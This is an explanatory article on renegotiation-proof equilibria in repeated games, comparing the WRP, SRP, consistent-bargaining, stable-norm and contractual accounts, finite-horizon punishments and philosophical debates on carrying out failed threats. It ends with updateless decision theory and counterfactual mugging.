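The threat in the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me" is to ignore a liar for ever. This is a form of grim trigger and fails WRP for the same reason. For a simple case, Kivinen and Kuzmics work out how far the decision-maker has to compromise instead.

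Suppose that in each period the correct answer to a question is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. The adviser knows the answer and reports it, truthfully or not, and the decision-maker then chooses 0 or 1. The decision-maker gets 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. The adviser gets 1 if the decision-maker chooses 1, correctly or not, and 0 otherwise. If the adviser is honest and the decision-maker always follows the advice, the adviser gets an average of 1/3 and the decision-maker gets 1. In the one-shot equilibrium, the decision-maker ignores the advice and always chooses 0, so the adviser gets 0 and the decision-maker gets an average of 2/3.

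Now let the decision-maker compromise by choosing 1 regardless of the advice with probability *x*, and following the advice otherwise. An honest adviser then gets 1/3 + 2x/3 and the decision-maker gets 1 − 2x/3. After a lie, the adviser has to repent by telling the truth while the decision-maker follows the advice only with probability *q* and otherwise chooses 0. This punishment gives the decision-maker 2/3 + q/3. An adviser who resisted would report 1 every time and get *q*. The punishment must therefore satisfy

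q < 1/3 + 2x/3 and 2/3 + q/3 ≥ 1 − 2x/3.

The first condition makes resisting worse for the adviser than the agreement, and the second ensures that the decision-maker doesn't lose by punishing. Both can hold only if x is greater than 1/4. The decision-maker must therefore give the adviser's preferred answer, whatever the truth, more than a quarter of the time, and can get only just under 5/6 instead of 1. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no other punishment does better.

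How much the decision-maker must concede depends on how likely each answer is. If the answer is 0 with probability α, the limit is 1 − α(1 − α)/(2 − α). It is lowest, at about 0.83, when α is about 0.59, and approaches 1 when either answer is almost certain. Without renegotiation, a patient decision-maker could get close to 1 for any α.

These calculations assume that players can see the probabilities with which others randomise. If they see only the true answer, the report and the decision, the decision-maker still cannot get close to 1, but the agreements just described survive only in a weaker sense, which assumes that players won't renegotiate unless both would gain more than some small amount. According to Kivinen and Kuzmics, the negative result also extends well beyond advice. In two-player games with suitably continuous payoffs, if only one combination of strategies gives a player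 the highest possible payoff, and that combination is not an equilibrium of the stage game, no WRP equilibrium can bring the player close to that payoff.

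## Rival accounts of what survives renegotiation

Weak renegotiation-proofness allows permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so most theorists treat it as necessary but not sufficient for an equilibrium to survive renegotiation, and they disagree about what to add. Others would drop the condition because they think players can have good reasons to carry out a punishment that hurts them all.

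### Comparing one agreement with another

Under Farrell and Maskin's stronger condition, a WRP equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if no other WRP equilibrium Pareto-dominates any of its continuations. In the running game, repentance is SRP whenever δ is at least 1/3, since all its continuations are efficient. Permanent defection is not SRP over that range. An SRP equilibrium can still be inefficient. In the modified game of stone, paper, scissors, the only WRP payoff is 1/3 each, so it is also SRP.

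SRP narrows the range of bargains open to two patient firms that choose quantities. Under WRP, each firm needs more than 1/9 of the maximum joint profit. Suppose firm 1 gets 1/5. To punish it, firm 2 has to produce at least 0.553 instead of the monopoly output of 0.5, because otherwise firm 1 could do too well by resisting. Together the firms then earn about 1% less than the maximum joint profit. During the punishment, both would prefer another WRP agreement that divides the full profit in almost the same way, so the original agreement fails SRP.

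Under strong renegotiation-proofness (SRP), punishments in this market can't waste any profit, so firm 2 must produce exactly 0.5 when it punishes firm 1. Firm 1 could then earn a quarter of the maximum joint profit by resisting the punishment. Farrell and Maskin therefore conclude that each firm must get more than a quarter under the agreement.

A wasteful punishment can still survive renegotiation if the punisher is already getting the most that any WRP equilibrium allows, which is 2 in the advertising game. A dirty campaign against a rival's heavy advertising gives the punisher 2 and the offender −2. If the firms then settle on 2 for the punisher and 1 for the offender, the punisher gets 2 throughout and can't gain from any other WRP agreement.

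The main difficulty is that some games, such as price competition between patient firms, have no SRP equilibrium. The punisher has to randomise its price, so it sometimes charges less than the monopoly price. Both firms would prefer some other WRP agreement to the punishment because of this lost profit. But any such agreement needs wasteful punishments too, and permanent competition at zero profit is worse for both.

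Farrell and Maskin also concede that SRP may be too demanding. An equilibrium fails SRP if both players prefer some other WRP equilibrium, even one that also fails SRP. It is unclear why the players would expect such an alternative to last.

Bernheim and Ray's solution, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, is to accept consistent sets of equilibria. A WRP set is consistent if it dominates every WRP set that dominates it. One set directly dominates another if some equilibrium in the first is better for both players than some equilibrium in the second, and it can dominate indirectly through a chain of such comparisons. Consistent sets always exist, but a set that dominates a consistent set may also be consistent, which leaves the players with no clear reason to keep the original set. For some payoffs and intermediate discount factors, the only consistent equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma are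 cyclical.

### Ray's objection to internal consistency

Ray argues that WRP is unsatisfactory even as a test of whether an agreement is consistent with itself. He uses this game:

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action | Player 2: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: second action** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: third action** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

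The outcomes (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both equilibria of the stage game, and neither dominates the other, so the set containing only these two payoff pairs is WRP. Suppose the players believe that only these outcomes will occur from tomorrow on. They could toss a coin to choose between the two, for an expected payoff of 1.5 each, and threaten anyone who misbehaves today with a payoff of 1 for ever. Ray says these threats let them sustain 8 each today.

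In the game as Ray prints it, the players don't need the threats, because neither would gain by deviating alone from (8, 8). The threats would matter if a player could get 9, and leave the other with 0, by switching from the first action to the second. Staying would then be worth 8(1 − δ) + 1.5δ and switching 9(1 − δ) + δ, so the threats would deter switching for any δ of at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, the players would get 2.15 each, more than either could get from any outcome in the original set.

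If the players expect the theory to hold tomorrow, they can do better today than it predicts, and tomorrow they can reason the same way again. WRP does not account for this because it compares an equilibrium's continuations only with each other, and not with the better agreements they could support.

### Punishments that every agreement would need

WRP and SRP both assume that players can forgive an offence today without changing what they expect after the next one. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, drops this assumption. Suppose two players are in the permanent punishment of grim trigger, and one proposes a return to cooperation under the same threat. After the next defection, they would want to start again for the same reason. If they can foresee this, they have no reason to trust the new agreement.

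Under Pearce's definition, players do not renegotiate to an equilibrium that they would all prefer to restart after some history. Grim trigger is therefore safe from a fresh start under grim trigger, but not from a move to repentance, because the injured player would never agree to restart a repentance agreement early and the players can expect its threats to hold.

Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, developed a related test for symmetric games, in which the players presumably have equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a continuation if some other self-enforcing agreement always gives every player, after any history, a higher payoff than the objector would get from that continuation. They call the resulting solution a consistent bargaining equilibrium.

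This test can give the opposite result from WRP. At δ = 0.9 in the running game, the lowest continuation payoff is 0 under grim trigger and 1.7 under repentance. If the players instead respond to a defection by both defecting for one period and then cooperating again, the lowest is 1.8. This also deters defection, which would yield 3 × 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.92 instead of the 2 from continued cooperation. An offender can object to repentance because this alternative never gives anyone less than 1.8.

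The same objection does not apply to the period of mutual defection. A player might ask to skip it and return to 2 at once, but without randomising, no self-enforcing agreement can give both players more than 1.8 after every history. At δ = 1/3, every such agreement leaves some player with 0 after some history, so the objection does not apply even to grim trigger.

The test relies on comparing one player's payoff with another's. Player 1 has to accept 1.8 because the alternative might one day give player 2 only 1.7. That seems fair between players in identical positions, but it is hard to apply when they differ in payoffs or bargaining power, and Pearce and colleagues confine it to symmetric games. The players must also resist making a single exception that would benefit both of them immediately.

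### When proposing forgiveness is a move in the game

Forgiveness can also be risky for the player forgiven. Geir Asheim, whose work Farrell and Maskin summarise, assumes that either player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. Suppose player 1 has defected in the running game, grim trigger now calls for mutual defection, and both agree to cooperate instead. Player 2 could defect after all, leaving player 1 with −1, and then invoke the original agreement, under which that defection was not a violation. Player 1 may therefore prefer the punishment to being forgiven.

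Safronov and Strulovici's model, in which proposals are moves in the game, gives a similar result. The players must carry out any equilibrium they agree on. Without this requirement, they could ignore all proposals, and every equilibrium of the original game would survive. A norm is the set of continuations that the players regard as possible. It is stable if rewards for refusing can defeat any proposal to leave it.

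Promising to reward player 2 for refusing can't deter player 1 from proposing player 2's favourite outcome, because no reward could be better for player 2 than that outcome. Player 1 can therefore count on getting roughly their own payoff from it, as long as both players are patient and opportunities to propose come up often.

In Abreu's game with low, medium and high outputs, firm 2's favourite outcome gives 15 to firm 2 and 3 to firm 1. With frequent opportunities to propose, no continuation can give firm 1 less than 3, so a punishment that holds an offender to 0 does not survive. Any feasible payoffs that give both firms more than 3 survive, however inefficient they are. If the chance of a proposal in each period is only 2(1 − δ), or 2% at δ = 0.99, the minimum falls from 3 to about 1.5.

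WRP is sometimes stricter than the stable-norm account and sometimes more lenient. In the advertising game, WRP limits each firm to 2, but under a stable norm a firm can get almost 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the folk theorem's payoffs survive under either account. In Ray's game as he prints it, both players have the same favourite outcome, so only 8 each for ever survives under a stable norm, while WRP also allows them to repeat (1, 2).

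A problem with this account is that the players have to treat a suggestion that would help both of them as an offence. One player might beg the other to ignore this convention once. Safronov and Strulovici reply that such a plea is itself a proposal, which the other player can expect a reward for refusing. This explains how the convention could last, but not why players who want to cooperate would adopt it. Their later paper, *Contestable Norms* (2018), finds that norms can stay inefficient however often people can challenge them, and that the degree of inefficiency depends on how much those people's interests conflict.

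### What happens if the talks fail

Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* (2013) specifies what the players do if they fail to agree. In each period, the players negotiate and can pay each other before they choose their actions. If they agree, they choose the continuation with the highest total payoff and divide the gain over disagreement according to fixed bargaining weights. If they don't, nobody pays anything and they follow a plan that may be bad for both. Past behaviour matters because it determines this plan.

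These rules define a contractual equilibrium, which works as follows in the running game at δ = 0.9, with equal bargaining weights. Suppose player 1 has defected:

1. If the talks fail, player 1 has to cooperate today while player 2 defects, for payoffs of −1 and 3.
2. Player 1 still owes most of the punishment tomorrow, when the players expect average payoffs of about 1.11 and 2.89. Failure is therefore worth 0.9 to player 1 and 2.9 to player 2, or 3.8 in total.
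3. If they agree, they can cooperate at once, for a total of 4. They split the extra 0.2 equally, so player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. Since cooperation pays each of them 2, player 1 has to compensate player 2 in money.

If player 1 refused to cooperate after the talks had failed, they would get 0 today and could expect 1 from tomorrow on. This is also worth 0.9, so the threat is credible. Expecting 1 after a defection deters players from defecting whenever δ is at least 1/2. A payment replaces the repentance, so the players never have to carry it out.

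Mutual defection would not work as the plan for failed talks. It would hurt both players equally, so with equal bargaining weights their next agreement would return both to a payoff of 2, and the offender would lose nothing. To deter an offence, failed talks must leave the offender in a weaker bargaining position.

Miller and Watson prove that finite two-player games have a contractual equilibrium at every discount factor, and that the highest total payoff is unique. But the model takes the bargaining weights as given, and changing them can greatly affect this total. Miller and Watson cite strikes and lockouts as evidence that people who disagree often act against their joint interest. In their model, however, the players always reach agreement, so explaining actual strikes would require adding, for example, private information or excessive optimism.

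### Fines and strong renegotiation-proofness

Money can also remove the existence problem with SRP. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) give each player wealth in every period that they can transfer to the other. An SRP equilibrium exists if this wealth is more than three times the largest payoff in the stage game and the players are patient enough. As δ approaches 1, all SRP payoffs become nearly efficient.

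Fines alone are not enough, because an offender can refuse to pay them. In the running game, a player who defects against a cooperator and pays nothing gets 3. If the agreement required both players to cooperate in every period, even during punishments, each could secure 3 by defecting and paying nothing. The agreement would then have to give each player at least 3, but they have only 4 to share. Some punishments must therefore interrupt cooperation.

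Baliga and Evans combine such interruptions with fines large enough that no other WRP agreement would be better for both players. They acknowledge that an offender might reject a very one-sided punishment as unfair, even if doing so lowered the offender's own payoff. SRP also doesn't determine how the players divide the gains, since patient players can sustain any efficient division that gives each more than the minmax payoff.

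The timing of payments also matters. In Baliga and Evans's model, players choose their actions and payments simultaneously. In Jonathan Levin's 2003 theory of informal employment contracts, the employer and worker can agree on a payment before the work begins. They can punish a breach by changing the next contract to give the offender less while the work continues. The contract can then remain the best available after every history, which Levin calls strong optimality.

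### The shortest punishment that works

Most of these accounts allow many possible agreements. In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) describes a model developed with Strulovici that often allows essentially one. It adds the rules that players return to efficient cooperation whenever they can renegotiate, and that opportunities to renegotiate come as often as possible without undermining cooperation. In effect, the players use the shortest punishment that still deters cheating.

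Suppose two firms share a monopoly profit of 1, and a firm that undercuts the other can take all of it for one period. A price war follows in which neither earns anything. If the war lasts one period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, a firm with share *s* will not undercut if s(1 + 0.9) ≥ 1, so each firm needs at least 0.526. They cannot both have that much. With a two-period war, each needs only 0.369, which leaves many possible divisions. If a one-period war has about a 12% chance of continuing for a second period, each firm needs exactly half, so this is the shortest war that can sustain collusion, and only with an equal split.

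If one firm has less to gain from cheating, it gets a smaller share. Suppose limited capacity lets firm 1 take only 0.6 by undercutting, while firm 2 can still take 1. A one-period war that breaks out with probability 2/3 is then enough to deter cheating, and gives the firms shares of 0.375 and 0.625. A firm might therefore invest in lower production costs partly to make its threat to cheat more valuable. The opposite can happen in a joint project, where a partner whose contribution becomes cheaper gains less by withholding it and so gets a smaller share.

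This prediction is easier to test than those of the other accounts, but it relies on the two rules. Safronov acknowledges that it is questionable whether players would always agree to efficient cooperation, since this amounts to forgiving the offender. The result also covers only games with two players who do not randomise during punishments. It has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where punishments need not be inefficient.

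### Three punishments compared

The accounts differ mainly in what they assume would happen after players agreed to forgive an offence. Under WRP and SRP, players can forgive one offence and still expect their threats to work next time. Pearce doubts this. In Safronov and Strulovici's first model, a player may not dare to suggest forgiveness at all. The table shows how each account applies to patient players. Grim trigger and repentance refer to the running game, and the price war is one that hurts both firms equally before they return to collusion.

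| Account | Grim trigger | Repentance | Cartel price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRP | Fails, since both prefer to resume cooperation | Survives | Fails, since both prefer to skip it |
| SRP | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Consistent bargaining equilibrium | Fails, since milder punishments work | Fails, since one period of mutual defection is milder for the offender | Survives only if every other agreement sometimes leaves a firm with as little |
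| Stable norms | A slightly milder version survives if players reward refusals to end it | Survives | Can survive if firms reward refusals to end it |
| Contractual equilibrium with equal bargaining weights | Does not deter, even as the plan for failed talks | Works as the plan for failed talks, but a payment replaces it | Does not deter, even as the plan for failed talks |
| Shortest sufficient punishment | Makes no prediction | Makes no prediction | Survives if it is no longer than necessary |

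## Punishment when the end is known

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma know that they will play exactly ten times. Nothing follows the tenth period, so both defect in it whatever has happened before. In the ninth period they know that their actions can't affect the tenth, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the players never cooperate, however patient they are.

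This backward unravelling occurs in any stage game with a single equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires the players to play that equilibrium in the last period after every history, so they can't use that period to reward or punish earlier play. The second-to-last period then becomes, in effect, the last one.

If threats need not be credible, the argument can fail. In Ozdaglar's game, where punishing gives player 2 a payoff of −100, the players could start with 6 each and finish on the stage-game equilibrium, with player 2 threatening to play R in the second period if player 1 deviates. Player 1 would gain 1 by deviating but lose 7 in the second period, so this is a Nash equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/7. In the prisoner's dilemma, even empty threats cannot sustain cooperation. In the last period in which anyone cooperates, a player who cooperates could gain 1 by defecting instead, and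 could then keep defecting for at least the 0 per period they would have received anyway.

People often do cooperate in experiments with finitely many periods, and *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains this by uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour. A player who thinks the other may be a habitual reciprocator, for example, has a reason to cooperate until late in the game. Another explanation, from the economist Roy Radner, is that players ignore small gains. With grim trigger over 100 periods, the best deviation is to defect in the last period, which raises a player's average payoff by only 0.01 per period.

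The economist Ariel Rubinstein has argued instead that people treat long finite games as infinite. Benoît and Krishna find it hard to believe that otherwise rational players would do this. They also point out that an infinite game gives no particular reason to expect the change in behaviour that experimenters typically see near the end.

They also show that cooperation can unravel even in a game with no final date. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, a lone defector x and a lone cooperator −3. The discount factor δ starts high and declines towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. When δ is 1/2, future cooperation is worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 today. If x is 5, a player gains 3 by defecting, so cooperation eventually becomes impossible and the players defect from the start, however slowly δ declines. If x is 4, a player gains only 2 by defecting, which is always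 less than the value of future cooperation, and sufficiently patient players can sustain the full range of folk-theorem payoffs.

### Finishing on a better or a worse equilibrium

Players can use the last period as a threat if the stage game has several equilibria. Ray's small game, which introduced the renegotiation objection earlier, has these payoffs:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
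|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When they play twice, the players can sustain 4 each in the first period by threatening to finish on 1 each instead of 3, provided δ is at least 1/2. A harsher threat is to finish with each player choosing B with probability 1/4 and C otherwise. Neither can gain by deviating from this, and each gets 3/4 on average, which lowers the threshold for δ to 4/9.

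In a longer game, the players can choose A in every period except the last. Without discounting, they each average 3.9 per period over ten periods and 3.99 over 100.

Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for such games. Their later synthesis states it for stage games in which every player gets different payoffs in at least two equilibria. As the game gets longer and δ approaches 1, the set of average payoffs in subgame-perfect equilibria approaches the whole set of feasible payoffs at or above the effective minmax. The folk theorem for infinitely repeated games covers essentially the same set.

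The proof treats the last few periods as a separate *end-game*, used only to punish earlier deviations. Suppose that one stage-game equilibrium pays 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and another pays them 1 and 2. The players plan to finish with four periods in which they play each equilibrium twice, for totals of 8 and 6. If player 1 deviates beforehand, they play the second equilibrium four times instead, and player 1 gets 4. If player 2 deviates, they play the first four times, and player 2 gets 4. Deviating therefore lowers player 1's end-game payoff by 4 and player 2's by 2. Repeating the end-game ten times raises these losses to 40 and 20.

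Each part of the end-game is an equilibrium of the stage game, so nobody has a reason to deviate during it. Its length can stay fixed as the rest of the game grows, so its effect on average payoffs becomes negligible. A player who deviates early faces the usual punishments, since there is still time to minmax them and reward the punishers. The end-game only has to deter deviations that come too late for this.

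Lones Smith found a weaker condition in 1995. Only one player needs to have two different equilibrium payoffs at first. The others can then use the end-game to make that player choose actions they would otherwise refuse, which may give a second player two different payoffs, and so on until every player can be threatened with a lower payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the process can't start, because neither player has more than one equilibrium payoff.

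### Renegotiation from the last period backward

The threat in Ray's game fails once the players can talk before the second period. More generally, a finite game makes it possible to work out exactly which threats survive renegotiation:

1. With one period left, list the payoffs from all equilibria of the stage game. Discard any that are worse for both players than another on the list.
2. With two periods left, find every payoff pair that the players can sustain when they use only the surviving payoffs as rewards and punishments. Again discard any that are worse for both than another.
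3. Repeat this for each earlier period until the start of the game.

Let R₀ be the list that survives the first step and Rₜ the list when the stage game remains to be played t more times after the current period. LSE's *Variations on Repeated Games* defines a payoff pair p as supportable if the players can choose actions a today and payoffs w, w¹ and w² from Rₜ such that

p = (1 − δ)u(a) + δw

and, for each player i,

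pᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)dᵢ(a) + δwᵢⁱ.

Here u(a) is today's payoff pair, and dᵢ(a) is the most player i could get today by deviating. The players continue with w if both comply, and with wⁱ if player i deviates. The next list, Rₜ₊₁, contains the supportable pairs that no other supportable pair Pareto-dominates.

Jamison (2014), in *Renegotiation Perfection in Infinite Games*, calls Benoît and Krishna's version of this definition the standard one for finite games. Finite games avoid much of the dispute between the rival definitions because the comparison can begin in the last period, when the players can only choose among equilibria of the stage game. The comparison then works backward, and each step considers only agreements whose threats have already passed the test. An infinite game has no last period, so a definition must specify in some other way which alternatives the players can trust.

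In Ray's game, only the payoff pair (3, 3) survives renegotiation when one period is left. With two periods left, the players therefore have no threat and must again play a stage-game equilibrium, and they will choose the one worth 3 each. The same argument applies at every longer horizon, so the players average 3 each however long the game lasts. Without renegotiation, 100 periods were enough for an average of 3.99 each. Cooperation unravels here just as it does when the stage game has only one equilibrium, even though this one has several.

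### A loan that grows and collapses

Ray also gives an example in which some threats survive and then disappear. A lender charges a fixed interest rate r, and a borrower can invest the loan in a good project, with a return of α per unit after interest, or a bad one, with a return of β. The lender chooses which project the borrower may use but earns the same from either. A borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty π. The bad project can absorb only a limited amount.

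In a one-period game, the borrower repays only if the repayment is no greater than the penalty. The largest safe loan is therefore

ℓ₀ = π/(1 + r).

With two periods left, the lender can also threaten to require the bad project next time. This threat survives renegotiation because the lender doesn't gain by dropping it. It would cost the borrower (α − β)ℓ₀, so the largest safe loan rises to

ℓ₁ = ℓ₀ + (α − β)ℓ₀/(1 + r).

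Suppose the interest rate is 10%, the penalty is 110, and the projects return 40% and 7% after interest. The bad project can absorb at most 135, and neither party discounts the future. The one-period loan is 100. With two periods left, defaulting would cost the borrower an extra 33, so the loan rises to 130. With three periods left, the extra cost is 0.33 × 130 = 42.9, which supports a loan of 139.

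But 139 is more than the bad project can absorb. Requiring the bad project would force the lender to lend less, so both parties would prefer the good one. With four periods left, the lender therefore cannot credibly threaten to treat a defaulter differently next period. Only the fixed penalty remains, so the loan falls back to 100.

| Periods left | Largest safe loan | Projects the lender could credibly require |
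|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Good or bad |
| 2 | 130 | Good or bad |
| 3 | 139 | Good only |
| 4 | 100 | Good or bad |
| 5 | 130 | Good or bad |
| 6 | 139 | Good only |

In a six-period game, the loans would be 139, 130 and 100, then the same sequence again. The loan shrinks even though nobody has defaulted, and both sides would gain from a larger one. If they did not renegotiate, the lender could threaten to punish the bad project with two periods of loans of 100, which would support a loan of about 171 with three periods left.

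Both sets of lecture notes make the loan grow too quickly. They add the value of each new threat to the previous loan, which would give 169 with three periods left. A borrower who defaults then has to use the bad project for one period, but gets the good one afterwards, just as a borrower who repaid would. The correct rule for later periods is therefore

ℓₜ₊₁ = ℓ₀ + (α − β)ℓₜ/(1 + r).

With these numbers, the loan can never exceed about 143. If the bad project could absorb 150, the loan would approach 143 and never collapse, although Ray claims that the loan must eventually pass any limit. The cycle can occur only if the limit on the bad project is low enough.

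The threat is also fragile because the lender is exactly indifferent between the projects. If the good project paid the lender even slightly more, both parties would always agree to use it, and the loan would stay at 100 in every period.

### Endings that the players rank differently

A threat is more secure if carrying it out benefits the other player. *Problem Set 9 Solution* (2004) works through a two-period game with the same two equilibria as above, which give players 1 and 2 payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The players want to start with an outcome that gives them 4 each. Only player 1 is tempted to deviate from it, for a payoff of 5.

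The players plan to play the first equilibrium in the final period, or the second if player 1 deviates. Player 1 then gets 4 + 3δ by complying and 5 + δ by deviating, so the threat deters the deviation when δ ≥ 1/2. This is the same threshold as in Ray's game, but here player 2 gets 2 from the punishment and only 1 from forgiving, so player 2 will refuse if player 1 asks for mercy before the second period. As with repentance in the infinite game, the punishment survives renegotiation because it rewards the injured party.

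However, the threat may support cooperation for only one period at a time. Suppose the players don't discount or randomise. With two periods left, cooperating and then playing the first equilibrium gives them totals of 7 and 5. Both prefer this to anything else they can sustain over two periods, so they will agree to it whatever happened earlier. They therefore have no threat to deter cheating when three periods are left, and must play a stage-game equilibrium in that period before they can cooperate. In a long game they cooperate only in every second period, for averages of 3.5 and 2.5, although an average of 4 each is feasible.

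In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1993) prove that as the game gets longer, the set of renegotiation-proof average payoffs approaches either a single point or an unbroken stretch of the efficient frontier. The single point may be inefficient, as it is in Ray's game.

For a simple case of the second kind, suppose a stage game has two equilibria, with payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2), and every other outcome gives both players 0. The players can divide the periods between the two equilibria in any proportion, and no feasible alternative is better for both. All these arrangements survive renegotiation, and in a long game their average payoffs fill the line segment from (2, 1) to (1, 2).

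Roughly, the theorem holds because small differences in average payoffs become large threats in a long game. If two different averages survive, the players must rank them in opposite orders, so each player can be threatened with a continuation that the other would refuse to renegotiate. A difference of 0.01 per period over 10,000 periods adds up to 100, enough to deter almost any deviation today. The players can then sustain better outcomes at the start, so inefficient agreements do not survive. If only one average survives, the players have no other average to use as a threat and can be stuck with an inefficient outcome.

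The result holds for two players, but Wen (1991) showed in a doctoral dissertation that it does not carry over to larger groups. In those groups, the limiting set must be either efficient or "dimensionally 'small'", meaning that it has too few dimensions for payoffs to vary freely. Wen also found that two games can have the same feasible payoffs, minmax payoffs and stage-game equilibria but very different renegotiation-proof outcomes.

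## Renegotiation as collective inconsistency, and agents that choose policies in advance

Economists call a plan dynamically consistent if the planner will still want to follow it at every stage. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*, extended this idea to groups. Players who agree to punish an offence and later agree to forgive it resemble a person who plans to save next month and then spends the money.

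As Ray summarises the requirement in *Dynamic Games*, an equilibrium must not, after any history, prescribe play that all the players would jointly want to change, but they can change only to a plan that would itself survive later deviations and renegotiation.

### One person and two players

Suppose someone who wants to run every morning adopts the rule that if they skip one morning, they will give up running for good. This is a grim trigger strategy that one person applies to themselves. Skipping a run would mean losing all their future runs, so they get out of bed. But after a skipped morning, they would rather start again than give up. If they know this in advance, they won't get out of bed because of the rule.

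Economists model such a person as a series of selves who each choose for one day. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, applies a single concept to both this problem and renegotiation, and argues that subgame perfection is too weak a test even for one person. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, study a series of governments that each decide how much the country consumes and invests. There are many subgame-perfect equilibria because the governments can't coordinate their beliefs about each other. Requiring renegotiation-proofness leaves only the equilibrium with the highest long-run capital stock.

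Renegotiation-proofness is much stricter for one person than for two. Each morning, the runner can rank all the continuations and will drop any that is worse than another. If every morning presents the same choice, all continuations must be worth the same, a condition that the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proposed in 1996. The runner then has no worse continuation to use as a threat. Two players can rank continuations differently. A punishment such as repentance can therefore survive, because one of them gains from it.

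A group's change of plan also needs everyone's consent, at least as Farrell and Maskin define renegotiation, so one player can preserve the threat by refusing. Under grim trigger, if player 2 insists on defecting after an offence, player 1's best response is to defect too.

Distrust is one reason to refuse. In Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation*, players are likely to doubt the promises of someone who has already cheated. This assumption allows much more cooperation than WRP in some games, but in others it rules out efficient equilibria even as δ approaches 1. A player might also have a right to refuse. In Peter DeMarzo's 1988 work, which Farrell and Maskin summarise, any player can insist on the original agreement at any time. A new plan can then last only if everyone prefers it both now and at every later stage. Patient players can again sustain all the folk theorem's payoffs in two-player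 games where no single outcome is best for both.

The comparison with the runner is also misleading because the plans change for different reasons. The runner minds the effort more in the morning than they did the night before, whereas players in a repeated game have a constant discount factor and want the same things throughout. They abandon the punishment because it was meant to prevent an offence that has already happened. A closer parallel is a single person with stable preferences whose threat has failed to deter an offender.

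### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Philosophers debated this case in the 1980s, mostly with nuclear deterrence in mind. Suppose a country would lose 10 if attacked and another 5 if it retaliated, and retaliating would repair none of the damage. If a sincere intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to 10%, it lowers the expected loss from 5 to 1.5. The country therefore has good reason to form the intention, but after an attack it has no such reason to act on it.

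David Gauthier argued in a 1984 paper on deterrence that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it. David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains* that it can be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior". On his view, the benefits of the commitment justify making it but do not make the retaliation rational. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* sets out a moral version of the objection, that no truly moral agent could understand what retaliation involves and still be willing to inflict so much harm for no purpose.

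Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) departs from his earlier position. Under his revised test, a plan passes if carrying it out leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. Assurances can pass this test. Suppose two farmers promise to help with each other's harvests, and each loses 1 by helping and gains 3 from being helped. The second farmer to help ends up with 2 instead of 0. A failed nuclear threat does not pass, because a country that retaliates loses 15, and without the threat it would have lost at most 10.

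The revised test is less clear-cut in a repeated game, because a threat may work for some time before it fails. Under grim trigger in the running game at δ = 0.9, if the other player defects in the first period, the injured player's average payoff is −0.1, which is worse than the 0 from never cooperating. If the defection comes in the second period, the average is 0.11. In that case the injured player has gained from the threat over the whole relationship, even after carrying it out, although forgiving would give a higher payoff from that point on.

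MacIntosh uses "the received theory" for the view that an action is rational only if it advances the agent's aims. Gauthier meant his theories to also count some actions that don't advance those aims as rational, provided that intending them leads others to advance the aims. MacIntosh argues that both of Gauthier's theories in fact allow only the actions that the received theory allows, so they justify neither assurances nor threats. He thinks the correct theory would justify both.

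The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a more general position in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what they will want later and adopts only plans they will then want to follow. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because they adopted it. In the deterrence example, a sophisticated country does not count on its own retaliation, so it expects to lose 5. It would give up as much as 3.5 for a machine that retaliated automatically, while a resolute country gets the same protection without one.

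Players who renegotiate are like sophisticated choosers, because they can rely only on punishments they will still want to carry out. Resolute players could use any subgame-perfect punishment. However, McClennen's readers disagree about what resoluteness is. If resoluteness is an ability to bind oneself, Lewis could accept that some people have it and still call the retaliation irrational. McClennen needs the stronger claim that having adopted a plan can itself be a good reason to follow it.

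### Updateless decision theory

A similar idea came up in 2009 in discussions on the forum LessWrong about how an artificial agent should make decisions. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced a puzzle called counterfactual mugging that March. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 if the coin had landed heads.

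Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a decision theory under which the agent pays anyway. In his version, the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is always right, an agent that pays ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends up with $100 either way. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this a problem of dynamic inconsistency, because agents following the standard theories refuse to pay after heads but would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

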